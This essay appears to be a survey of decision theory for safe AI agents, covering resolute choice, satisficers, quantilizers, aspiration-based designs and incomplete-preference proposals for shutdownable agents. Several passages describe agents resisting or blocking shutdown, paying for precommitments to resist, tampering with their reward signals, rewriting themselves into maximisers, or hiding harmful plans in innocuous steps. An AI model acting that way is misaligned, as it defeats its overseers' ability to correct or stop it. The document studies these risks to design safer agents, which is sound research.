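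The policy's main attraction also disappears when an agent violates Independence. Thornley proves that an agent with transitive strict preferences never has to act against any of them if it follows the policy and reasons backwards. The proof assumes that the agent ranks the remaining options the same way throughout, but the variance-penalising agent does not. Before the toss it ranks "A if tails" below the lock, so if it turns the lock down, the policy rules out A. On tails it strictly prefers A to B, so following the policy means acting against that preference. A later section discusses why an agent with incomplete preferences gives up so much less by being resolute.

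### Wise choice

A sophisticated agent takes its later preferences as given, while on the revision approach a resolute agent adjusts them to fit its plan. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz (1995) argues that an agent can combine foresight with adjustment, which he calls wise choice. He attributes the apparent conflict to two assumptions, both of which wise choice rejects. Defenders of sophisticated choice assume that preferences are separable. Defenders of resolute choice assume reduction to normal form, meaning that an agent should act in a decision tree exactly as if it had picked a whole plan at the start.

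In the coin toss, the agent therefore reasons backwards but asks what it will want on tails *given that it has planned B and has run the risk of missing the 12*. If it predicts that it will want B, it can adopt the free plan. If it predicts that it will want A, it pays 0.2 for the lock. So whether the agent should behave like a resolute or a sophisticated chooser depends on how its preferences respond to its plans. This is a sensible way to divide the cases, and for an artificial agent, engineers can test this part of the philosophical dispute. The approach does not settle whether preferences *ought* to respond in that way, so Gustafsson's objections to revision and to fine-grained preferences still need an answer.

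In *Safeguards of a disunified mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) examines arguments in which a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent exploits it for a sure gain. He suggests that these arguments work only against an agent that decides issues separately instead of jointly. The axioms then protect agents that want to be free to decide one issue at a time. Joint decisions can be burdensome and inconvenient when they stretch over time. They may be especially hard for software that engineers often restart, or that runs in many copies without a shared record of its plans.

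### Every gamble still to come

Thoma argues in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that an agent that makes decisions jointly should include all of its future choices. An agent that does so may lose almost all of its aversion to small risks.

The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a series of a hundred such bets. The series has an expected gain of $5,000 and a less than 0.5% chance of ending in a loss, so both answers sound reasonable. But Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the series must also refuse the series.

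Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility can accommodate the colleague. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each step up to the next better one, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Take r(p) = p² and let utility equal money. The single bet is then worth

−100 + (½)² · 300 = −25,

so the agent declines it. A hundred bets together are worth $4,004.56, or about $40 each, and the agent would already accept a package of three. As the number of bets grows, the value per bet approaches $50, which is the plain average.

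Suppose the hundred bets are spread over a hundred days. A sophisticated agent that knows when the series ends reasons back from the last day and refuses every bet, although it would pay up to $4,004.56 to bind itself to accept them all. A resolute agent plans to accept them all and then does, so an observer would see no sign of its risk aversion.

Real agents rarely face the same bet a hundred times, but they constantly take small risks over transport, meals and savings, and under Buchak's weighting the value of each risk depends on the others. Many decision theorists hold that a choice based on a simplified problem is rational only if the agent can expect to choose the same way after considering everything relevant. Thoma argues that, by this standard, a resolute agent should treat small gambles almost exactly as an expected utility maximiser would. Buchak's theory then fails to justify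 the ordinary caution that motivated it.

The theory can avoid this problem either by letting agents choose how far ahead to look or by letting them be resolute only on some occasions. Thoma objects that, in both cases, the same preferences fit an agent that takes every bet, none or a few, so the weighting no longer describes a steady degree of caution.

The problem matters in practice for a designer who adds risk aversion to make an agent careful, and its severity depends on how risk is measured. The table applies four rules to Samuelson's bet, with the weights in the last two chosen so that a single bet is worth −$25.

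| Rule | One bet | 100 bets planned together |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted expected utility, r(p) = p² | −$25 | $4,004.56 |
| CVaR at level ½ | −$100 | about $3,806 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | −$25 | $4,250 |
| Mean minus 1/300 of the variance | −$25 | −$2,500 |

The variance penalty does not fade, because the variances of independent bets add up just as their means do. Exponential utility has the same property. But this holds only if the agent commits to the whole series in advance. If it can adjust its stakes as results come in, a longer horizon makes it bolder under the variance penalty too. The resolute investor in the earlier coin-betting example stakes 1 when expecting a single round, 1.25 in the first of two rounds, and about 7.5 in the first of ten. A designer who tuned the penalty by watching single choices could therefore be surprised by how much the agent risks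 when it plans over a longer period.

### Rational, possible, buildable

Whether resolve is rational, whether it is possible, and whether engineers can build it are separate questions. Much of the disagreement comes from answering one of them with an argument about another.

Whether it is rational for an agent to carry out a plan it no longer prefers depends on what counts as the agent's ends and on whether a past plan can be a reason, and Thoma and Gustafsson disagree about this. Whether it is possible depends partly on what "preference" means. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, as some people hold, nobody can act against a preference, and an agent that takes B on tails prefers B. Gustafsson instead defines a preference as a disposition to rank the options in one's mind if one were to compare them. On that definition an agent can rank A above B and still take B, and he objects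 only that this would be irrational. For example, a program could score A above B and then run a stored instruction to take B.

Such a program also shows that engineers can build simple forms of resolve, whether or not resolve is rational. It is harder to know whether a more capable agent would stay resolute. Suppose an agent reviews its own rules and discards those it sees no reason to follow. If it found Gustafsson's objection convincing, it would abandon its plan on tails, just when the designer was relying on it. If an agent never reconsiders whether to follow its plan, the objection may still be a fair criticism of the agent, but it gives us no reason to expect the agent to take A.

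## Does a satisficing agent keep satisficing over many steps?

Whether a satisficing agent is easier to hold to a plan than a maximiser depends on what the designer means by satisficing. It might be expected to be easier, because a slightly better offer halfway through gives it less reason to switch. The designer can build the target into the utility function, so that utility stops rising at that point, have the agent accept any option whose expected value meets the target, or have it pick at random among the better options.

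### A utility function that stops rising

Suppose an agent makes paperclips, and its utility is the number it has made, up to a maximum of nine, so a tenth paperclip adds no utility in itself. The agent's utility depends only on what actually happens, so it satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory and keeps to its plans as long as it remembers its count.

The agent does gain from being surer that it has nine paperclips. If it is 99% sure, and would otherwise have eight, its expected utility is 8.99, and anything that makes nine more likely raises that figure. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, pictures such an agent obsessively counting its paperclips. It might also make spares, or lock the factory so that nobody can take any. If it could succeed 99% of the time by ordinary means and 99.9% of the time by seizing a steelworks, it would seize the steelworks.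 A penalty for effort would end the counting once the penalty for a recount exceeded the expected gain, but it would not prevent a drastic step that took little effort. This agent has no trouble keeping to its plans, but it maximises expected utility at every step.

Some designs also lower the reward when the agent overshoots, but the agent may overshoot anyway. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a level near a target for 100 steps. At each step the model chose how much to add, and the level also changed at random by between −5 and +3. Each unit added earned a point, but once the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the distance. Adding about one unit per step would have offset the random changes on average. In this and similar tasks, the models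 often did well for tens of steps and then drifted, sometimes adding more and more even though they lost points by doing so. Both models are old, and each had only ten runs per task, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) found a different failure in agents trained by reinforcement learning on two gridworld tasks. The agents earned reward for relieving three internal needs, and they could also tamper with the need levels that the reward depended on. They tampered instead of solving the task, even though on every sampled layout solving it would have earned more than the most they could get from relief. A cap on reward reduces what an agent can gain from extremes, but a learning algorithm can still settle on a shortcut that earns less than solving the task would.

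### Any option that meets the target

Now suppose the agent accepts any option whose *expected* number of paperclips is at least nine. It may then accept a gamble that yields 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and otherwise none, because the expected yield is ten. The agent whose utility stops increasing at nine paperclips would consider this gamble practically worthless.

If we treat the agent as indifferent among all acceptable options, it violates Independence. It prefers eight paperclips to seven, but it is indifferent between an even chance of eight or twelve and an even chance of seven or twelve, because the means of both gambles, 10 and 9.5, are acceptable.

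The rule also leaves open which acceptable option the agent takes. An agent that takes the quickest one is maximising speed. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) instead uses a method that maximises one objective as a language model generates text, while keeping the others above set thresholds. The paper does not establish whether this prevents a model from over-optimising its reward, and the main objective still has no ceiling.

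Armstrong argued that an agent with an expected-value target, such as a certain expected number of paperclips, is likely to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser in the same position would produce at least as many expected paperclips, because it would always make the best decision and a satisficer sometimes would not. So if the satisficer has a strategy that meets the target, it can also meet the target by rewriting itself as a maximiser and letting its new self choose the strategy. This is the easier option when the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers can rule out every variant of this kind of self-rewriting.

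A commenter replied that an agent would be satisfied to stay as it is if it already expects to meet its target. Armstrong answered that staying a satisficer might not meet the target, since if it always did, the agent would never get anything done. But this assumes that staying a satisficer means doing nothing. An agent can stay a satisficer and carry out an ordinary plan that yields nine paperclips. The target then gives it no reason to rewrite itself, even if rewriting itself would be easier, unless it also cares about ease.

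The argument therefore shows only that the rule permits rewriting, a worry that also arises for agents that leave some options unranked. Permission alone may be a problem for a designer who wants to forbid rewriting. The rule also permits the agent to build a separate maximiser, which could keep running after the satisficer has what it needs.

Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the target in future does not help. Armstrong pointed out that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because an agent that learns nothing more never has to lower its expected utility. This is an extreme version of the drone's refusal to hear a forecast.

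### A target that starts again

Another commenter found a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to rewrite itself. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine and, if she turns them down, ten. She would accept the nine because they meet her target, so her expected result before the toss is ½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. She can meet it only by rewriting herself as a maximiser, because she would then wait for the ten and her expected result would be ½ · 8 + ½ · 10 = 9.

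Sally runs into difficulty because she applies the whole target again after the toss, just as the agent with a cap on expected impact applied its whole cap again at the junction. A single instruction to refuse the first prize would be enough, so she does not need to become a maximiser. She could also plan to refuse it. This takes less resolve than the variance-penalising agent needed, because both nine and ten are acceptable to her in the final and she does not have to choose against a preference.

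Armstrong took the example to mean that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies, as an updateless agent does, would often behave like a maximiser. Sally does so only because nine is the best expected result the show offers. If her target were 8.7, she would need an average of 9.4 from the final, and she could get it by taking the nine with probability 60% and otherwise waiting for the ten, whereas a maximiser would always wait.

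### Passing the target down the tree

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have built a family of designs around updating the target in this way. *Aspiration based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm* presents the simplest, in which the agent aims for an expected total equal to its target rather than one at or above it. The agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each point in the tree. When a chance event sends it into a branch, it sets a new target at the same relative height in that branch's range.

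Suppose the target is 6 and there are two equally likely branches. The agent can achieve anything from 0 to 4 in one and from 4 to 12 in the other, so its overall range, averaged across the branches, is 2 to 8. The target lies two thirds of the way up that range. The points two thirds of the way up the two branches' ranges are 8/3 and 28/3, which average 6.

This works in general because the rescaling is linear. If branch j has probability p_j and a range from L_j to H_j, and λ is the relative height of the target, then the branch targets average

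Σ p_j · [(1 − λ)L_j + λH_j] = (1 − λ)L + λH,

where L and H are the ends of the overall range. The right-hand side is the original target.

An agent that forgot its new target and went back to 6 would average only 5, because it could get no more than 4 in the first branch and would aim for 6 in the second. Remembering the target is a weak form of resolve. The agent is not tempted to abandon the target, because it does not regard a higher total as better. But the agent violates separability. If the first branch offered 0 to 8 instead of 0 to 4, the overall range would be 2 to 10 and the target would lie halfway up. The agent would then aim for 8 in the second branch instead of 28/3, although nothing in that branch had changed.

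*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fact that for every policy with memory, some policy without memory has the same expected total. A designer could therefore calculate a policy without memory in advance. The agent would have to store that policy instead of its target, and not work out a new policy halfway.

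A target for the average does not by itself prevent extremes. In the example, the agent could also reach an average of 6 by maximising with probability two thirds and minimising with probability one third. Heitzig and colleagues warn that an agent using this method to restore the pre-industrial climate might randomise between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm looks for intermediate actions instead.

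In one example, a robot shops for apples and aims to bring home 2.5 on average. If it walks, it always reaches the market, but if it takes public transport, it arrives only two times in three. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Taking public transport therefore lets it bring home between 2 and 4 apples on average, and its target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way up that range. If it arrives, its new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from three to six. It meets this target by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4.

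The algorithm does not always avoid extremes. Suppose the robot considers only walking, with a range of 3 to 6, and staying at home, which yields nothing. Neither range contains 2.5, so it walks with probability five sixths. If it walks, it then has to buy three apples, just as a minimiser would.

Dima and colleagues extend the design to ranges of acceptable totals and to several quantities at once, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. With this extension, an agent that starts as a satisficer can become stricter than a satisficer. Suppose the agent in the two-branch example accepts any expected total from 6 to 8, where 8 is the highest it can achieve. The middle of this range, 7, is five sixths of the way from the lowest achievable expected total to the highest. In the branch that offers 4 to 12, the equivalent point is about 10.7, and the agent centres a range of the same width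 there, from 9.7 to 11.7. This range excludes 12, so the agent is not allowed to maximise in that branch. In the other branch, the full width doesn't fit, so the agent has to narrow the range to 2.7 to 4.

These rules usually leave the agent several acceptable actions. Dima and colleagues propose choosing among them with safety criteria, such as staying close to a default policy or avoiding states from which a malfunctioning agent could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against fully optimising these criteria, for the same reason they avoid maximising performance on the task, so the criteria should only make some actions more likely than others.

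The guarantee also requires an accurate model of the environment and an achievable target. An agent that is still learning may not know which targets are achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that chooses repeatedly among the same options. It scores each option by multiplying the option's share of past trials by its average result minus the target. If the target is too high, the agent keeps switching between options. For example, two options might have average results of 0.6 and 0.4. With a target of 0.5, the better option has a positive score that grows with use, so the agent stays with it. With a target of 0.8, both scores are negative and using an option lowers its score further, so the agent picks the worse option about a third of the time in the long run.

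### Sampling from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a formal version of satisficing. The agent starts from a reference distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to γ. With q = 1 it samples from γ itself, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions that have nonzero probability under γ.

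Narrowing the choice to a fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets less.) The quantilizer's probability P(a) of taking action a is therefore never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any harm the action does that the utility function leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Then

Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference, even if the designer does not know what the harm might be. If a person doing the job would cause a disaster once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause one at most once in 1,000 times. No other way of choosing that meets this bound for every possible harm gives more expected utility. If the harm comes from a single action a, the bound requires P(a) to be at most γ(a)/q, and the quantilizer gives the best actions as much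 probability as that allows.

MIRI uses the bound to answer Armstrong's worry that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, since it is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If building a maximiser has a probability of one in a million under the reference distribution, the quantilizer builds one with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

How well a quantilizer protects against harm depends on its reference distribution. If ordinary actions often do great harm but also bring equally great benefits that offset it, a quantilizer may multiply the harm by ten without keeping the benefits. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

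### One draw or many

The bound on expected harm is looser when an agent draws a new action at each step than when it draws one complete plan. If it draws a whole plan from the best tenth, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the reference. If it draws separately at each of three steps, each draw can make an action ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of three can become 1,000 times as likely. Suppose harm occurs only when all three actions come from the best tenth at their step. The reference then causes harm in one run out of 1,000, the agent that draws a whole plan in at most one out of 100, and the agent that draws at each step in every run.

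| Steps | Bound with one draw, q = 0.1 | Bound with a draw at each step, q = 0.1 | Fraction per step that keeps the bound at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | best 10% |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | best 46% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | best 79% |
| 100 | 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ | best 98% |

The last column shows how few actions an agent can exclude at each step if it draws at every step and must keep the original bound. Over 100 steps, it can exclude only the worst 2% each time, so it does little more than imitate the reference. The chain rule for KL divergence gives the same result, because each draw has a divergence of ln(1/q) from the reference and these divergences add up. Three draws with q = 0.1 give 3 · ln 10 = ln 1,000.

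A quantilizer that draws a whole plan keeps its bound only if it resolutely follows that plan, which will usually not be the one it ranks highest. If an engineer restarts it after every step and it draws a new plan from the best tenth of those remaining, the bound over three steps is again 1,000.

Separate draws are much safer if the harm is a sum of independent amounts, one per step, and no step affects later ones. Each amount is then at most 1/q times what it would be under the reference, and so is the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalises this case by treating the unknown harm as a penalty term in the reward. The resulting policy can depend on the current state alone, so the agent need not remember its earlier actions.

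But harm does not always add up in this way. Suppose a program buys or sells one share each minute, and the reference chooses between the two at random. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the record as software. Making any one choice certain only doubles its probability, and no single trade does any damage. The whole sequence could still encode a malicious program, which the reference would almost never produce. Drawing at each step would also be very unlikely to produce it, but a designer who checked only the individual trades could not rule it out. An agent could also split the task of building a maximiser into many ordinary-looking steps.

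There is little direct evidence on how quantilizers behave in practice. One participant in a discussion of a proposal for risk-averse AI from the research organisation Forethought said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. As a rough substitute that needs no training, the agent can draw N candidates from a reference model and take the best. Any candidate is then at most N times as likely to be chosen as it would be under the reference model.

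*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta et al., 2026) tests this method on language-model agents doing long tasks in a computer terminal. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight actions and a more capable model chose which to execute. Accuracy rose by 5–10%, and the agents took fewer turns and repeated failed commands less often. The experiments measured performance, not rare harms, so they do not show how close such an agent comes to its worst case. With eight candidates per turn, the worst case is that some 20-turn sequence becomes about a billion billion times as likely as under the reference.

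Choosing among eight complete attempts would keep the factor at eight, but Bhandari and colleagues point out that each attempt needs its own copy of the environment, which is hard to arrange when the agent works on a user's machine. Choosing at every turn avoids this problem because the agent executes only the selected action.

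## Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid loss and keep them incomplete?

Some designers want an agent with preferential gaps instead of one that settles for "good enough". Such an agent has no preference between some pairs of options, and improving one option in a pair need not create a preference. If it has no preference between earlier and later shutdown, it has no reason to give anything up to change when it is shut down.

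*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) builds a proposal on this idea. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent that satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between any two of different lengths. If it wants paperclips, it prefers making five in two steps to making four in two steps, but has no preference between five in two steps and 500 in ten. In this paper, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

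Ordinary indifference would not reliably stop the agent from resisting or seeking shutdown. If the agent were exactly indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, one more paperclip on the long one would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and one more on the short one would give it a reason to seek shutdown. Theorems by Nate Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show more generally that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when shutdown comes. Under POST, the agent still has no preference between the short trajectory and the long one, however much either improves.

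### Drifting into a loss

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is a money pump. Let A be five paperclips with shutdown after two steps, A− four paperclips with shutdown after two steps, and B three paperclips with shutdown after ten. The agent prefers A to A− and has no preference between B and either A or A−. It starts with A and may swap it for B. If it does, it may then swap B for A−. This decision tree is called the single-souring money pump.

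A myopic agent has no objection to either swap. If it tosses a fair coin at each choice, it ends with A− a quarter of the time, although it could have kept A. Its preferences allow this loss but don't require it, whereas the professor with cyclic preferences had to pay.

A resolute agent compares the three plans at the start, rules out A− because A is better, and picks A or B. If it picks B, it keeps B.

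A sophisticated agent also avoids the loss if it can predict its second choice. If it would take A−, it keeps A, and if it would keep B, either first choice avoids A−. But Gustafsson's discussion of Completeness includes pumps that work against sophisticated agents. A simple way to exploit one is to offer the worse option first. Suppose the agent can take A− immediately or go on to choose between A and B. It predicts that it would choose B, so its first choice is between A− and B. It has no preference between those, so it may take A−, although it could have gone on and chosen A. Its prediction was correct, but it never compared A− with A.

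Being resolute requires much less here than in the coin-toss tree, where the agent had to take the option it liked less. In the single-souring pump, the resolute agent only has to keep B when it could have A−, and it has no preference between the two. Gustafsson's objection to relying on past options still applies, but the agent needs some way to choose between options it does not rank, and it can do so by remembering A.

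### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this way of breaking ties into a general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent proceeds in two steps:

1. It discards every available plan that it strictly disprefers to another, along with any plan that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one.
2. Among the plans that remain, it picks any that did not lose to a better plan at an earlier point.

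At the second choice in the single-souring pump, B and A− both pass the first step, but A− fails the second because the agent preferred A to it at the start. The agent uses the second step only to choose among plans it already finds acceptable, so the step never overrides a present preference.

Petersen asks that the agent's preferences never force it into a sure loss, and never even permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The results below require only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, so the preferences need not be fully transitive.

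| Way of choosing | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Nobody can force it into a sure loss under certainty, but it may drift into one | Not covered |
| Naive | May drift into a loss | Avoids dominated plans, if the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated | Can miss a sure gain | Avoids dominated plans, even without that condition |
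| Resolute | Avoids dominated plans by construction | Needs no further help |

Without the rule, sophisticated agents are not guaranteed to avoid loss, even when they handle ties carefully. Rabinowicz suggested a procedure in which an agent facing a tie at a later point solves the tree once for each way of breaking the tie, then picks the solution it likes best. Petersen proves that this does not guarantee protection from loss, because an agent reasoning backwards compares options only locally. Adding the rule restores the guarantee.

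The naive agent benefits most from the rule. If it uses the rule to break ties, it can keep reconsidering its plans without harm, unlike a naive agent with a variance penalty. But it has to remember what it has had. If an engineer restarts it while it holds B, and it has forgotten that it once had A, it may take A−, which is worse than A.

### Does the agent end up completing its preferences?

The rule makes an agent that has turned down A always keep B over A−, as if it preferred B. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that gaps in preferences lead agents into dominated strategies. If agents can avoid those strategies only by acting as if they had filled the gaps, the gaps may disappear with experience, along with the agents' neutrality about shutdown. Petersen calls this worry trammelling.

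The first reply distinguishes what an agent may choose from what it does choose. Once a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that the mule preferred the hay. A complete ranking that fits the agent's behaviour in one situation will also fail in another. Suppose an observer sees the agent choose at random between A and B and concludes that it is indifferent. If it were, it would always choose a slightly better version of B over A, but it still chooses at random.

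Wentworth answered in the comments that this redefines the problem. In his view, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If it picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it might stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen agreed that the rule alone does not make an agent accept shutdown, which also requires Thornley's other conditions. The rule is meant to keep several options acceptable when the agent chooses. Wentworth's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the rule is a complete solution.

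Another commenter described an agent that holds A and can trade it for B, then trade B for A+, an improved version of A. The rule forbids keeping A, because A+ is better. Petersen points out that the agent is still free to stop at B or continue to A+. However, it must make the first trade. If A and B differ in whether someone has pressed the button, the agent must affect whether the button is pressed to avoid a dominated plan.

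Petersen also gives limits on how far trammelling can go when an agent meets choices it had not considered. No gap closes if the new choices lead only to outcomes the agent already knew were available, but some gaps can close if the choices introduce new outcomes. For instance, an agent that has turned down A for B may then discover that it can exchange B for A−, and an extended version of the rule makes it refuse.

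The limit depends on how outcomes divide into classes, where the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class and no two in different classes. However many choices the agent faces, it can still choose arbitrarily among at least one outcome per class, the best in each. For an agent that satisfies POST, each trajectory length is a class, so the best trajectory of each length always remains acceptable. The proof assumes that preference and comparability are transitive and that the tree contains no chance events. The last assumption is a serious limitation, since an agent in the world faces chance events all the time.

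### From gaps to ignoring probabilities

If an agent saw resisting and allowing shutdown as a choice between trajectories of different lengths, under POST it would choose at random, so it would sometimes resist. Thornley replies that a competent agent never sees the choice this way. Whatever the agent does, shutdown might come at any of several times, and its actions only change the probability of each. An agent that assigned zero probability to a possible length could never raise that probability by updating on evidence, and would accept a bet against that length at any odds.

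The agent therefore chooses between gambles over trajectories, and Thornley argues from POST to a rule for such choices:

1. Given some further conditions, POST extends to gambles. The agent has preferences only between gambles that give positive probability to the same set of lengths.
2. A competent agent that has no preference among several results does not pay to change their odds. If you have no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel, you will not bribe the seller to bias the wheel.
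3. Moving probability from one length to another changes the odds of results among which the agent has no preference, so it will not pay to do so.

Under the resulting condition, called Neutrality, the agent chooses X over Y if X is at least as good given every possible length and better given at least one, however likely each length is. Thornley earlier called a similar condition Timestep Dominance.

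In the main example, an agent that wants paperclips can leave its shutdown button alone or block it. It loses one paperclip by blocking the button but becomes much more likely to stay on longer.

| Action | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Block | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

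An agent that maximises expected paperclips blocks the button, but a neutral agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, and leaves it alone.

Thornley uses this example to answer the trammelling worry. Trammelling can turn a gap into a strict preference, but it does not reverse a strict preference that the agent already has, and the agent strictly prefers Leave to Block. For trammelling to undermine that preference, the agent would first have to face a choice between one paperclip with certain shutdown after one step and two paperclips with certain shutdown after two, and later regard both lengths as possible under each action. That would mean raising a probability from zero, which a competent agent does not do. This reply is stronger than counting the gaps that survive, because it concerns the choice that designers care about, but it depends on the agent already satisfying Timestep Dominance.

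Neutrality is silent when each option is better at some length. Suppose an agent can add $1 to a user's account now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late. Thornley adds transitivity and a weak form of Independence, sets a common scale for utilities at different lengths, and derives a stronger condition called Neutrality+. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

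Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where X_l is what X yields given length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the option in question. Here those probabilities are missing. With dollars as utilities, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when shutdown comes.

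The argument that such an agent accepts shutdown also assumes that resisting leaves it worse off at some trajectory length and better off at none. Thornley expects this to hold almost always, but describes exceptions. An agent might build a factory that happens to cover the only shutdown button. It might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose that, given a second step, blocking the button leads the agent to expect ten paperclips instead of two. Blocking then scores 0 + 10, against 1 + 3 for leaving the button alone, so the agent blocks it. Thornley answers that such an agent would get even stronger evidence of its power by resisting with very few resources, so its resistance would probably fail.

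### The conflict with Independence returns

The agent's preferences are incomplete over the full set of gambles, but Neutrality+ makes them complete among gambles with the same possible lengths. If a deployed agent only ever faces such gambles, the incompleteness serves its purpose in training, and money pumps that depend on it no longer work. But Thornley acknowledges that the agent violates Independence, so the conflict between its plans and later choices returns.

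In an example adapted from Thornley, an agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps, and then a coin toss determines what happens next. On heads, it runs for a third step and earns nothing more. On tails, its operators shut it down after the second step with probability 80%, and otherwise it earns another $3. The agent could plan to resist shutdown on tails, which would cost $0.20 and reduce the probability of early shutdown to 20%.

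| When the agent compares | Option | Expected dollars given two steps | Expected dollars given three steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Allow shutdown | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| Before the toss | Resist if tails | 1.80 | 3.24 | 5.04 |
| After tails | Allow shutdown | 2.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| After tails | Resist | 1.80 | 4.80 | 6.60 |

Before the coin toss, the agent prefers the plan to resist shutdown, because resisting would make more of its three-step lives profitable. If the coin lands tails, resisting no longer has that advantage and would only leave the agent worse off, so it then prefers to allow shutdown.

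A naive agent plans to resist shutdown but then does not. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not resist, and would pay up to about $0.42 for a robot that resists on its behalf. Thornley calls this kind of behaviour "managing the news". He expects that precommitments will usually either cost too much or, where they are cheap, be easy for people to notice. A fully resolute agent resists shutdown even though it prefers not to at the time.

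This is awkward for the proposal, because Thornley relies on resolute choice to explain why money pumps need not lead an agent to complete its preferences. The agent must be resolute enough to keep its preferential gaps, but must not stick to plans that it now strictly disprefers. Petersen's rule meets both conditions because it uses the past only to break ties. An agent that follows the rule while choosing naively would refuse A− in the pump and still allow shutdown after tails, which it would not do if it were trained to keep every plan.

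### Training agents to choose at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to satisfy POST while collecting coins in small gridworlds. In the main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin the agent can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

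Two measures correspond to the two parts of POST. Write P(l) for the probability that the agent's run has length l. Neutrality, in the sense of a score, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l),

which is 1 when the agent chooses each of two lengths half the time and 0 when it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

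Σ P(l) · E[coins | l] / (most coins achievable given l).

The training method, called DReST, groups runs in the same gridworld into a series and pays less for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. For a coin of value c in run i, the reward is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where N counts earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect at that length, and λ is between 0 and 1. Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths. After two short runs, a third short run earns 0.9 times the basic reward, while a long one earns 1.11 times as much. The agent cannot observe its earlier runs, so it cannot simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, every optimal policy has the highest possible scores on both measures.

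Agents trained in nine gridworlds, with 2,048 series of 64 runs, learned to be both useful and neutral. They did not need many more runs to learn to collect coins than agents trained with an ordinary reward.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models and tested whether it carried over to new situations. In gridworlds that the agents had not seen, neutrality was about 0.75 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another, versus 0 for agents trained on an ordinary reward. Usefulness was 0.74 with both algorithms, versus 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary-reward agents. The researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

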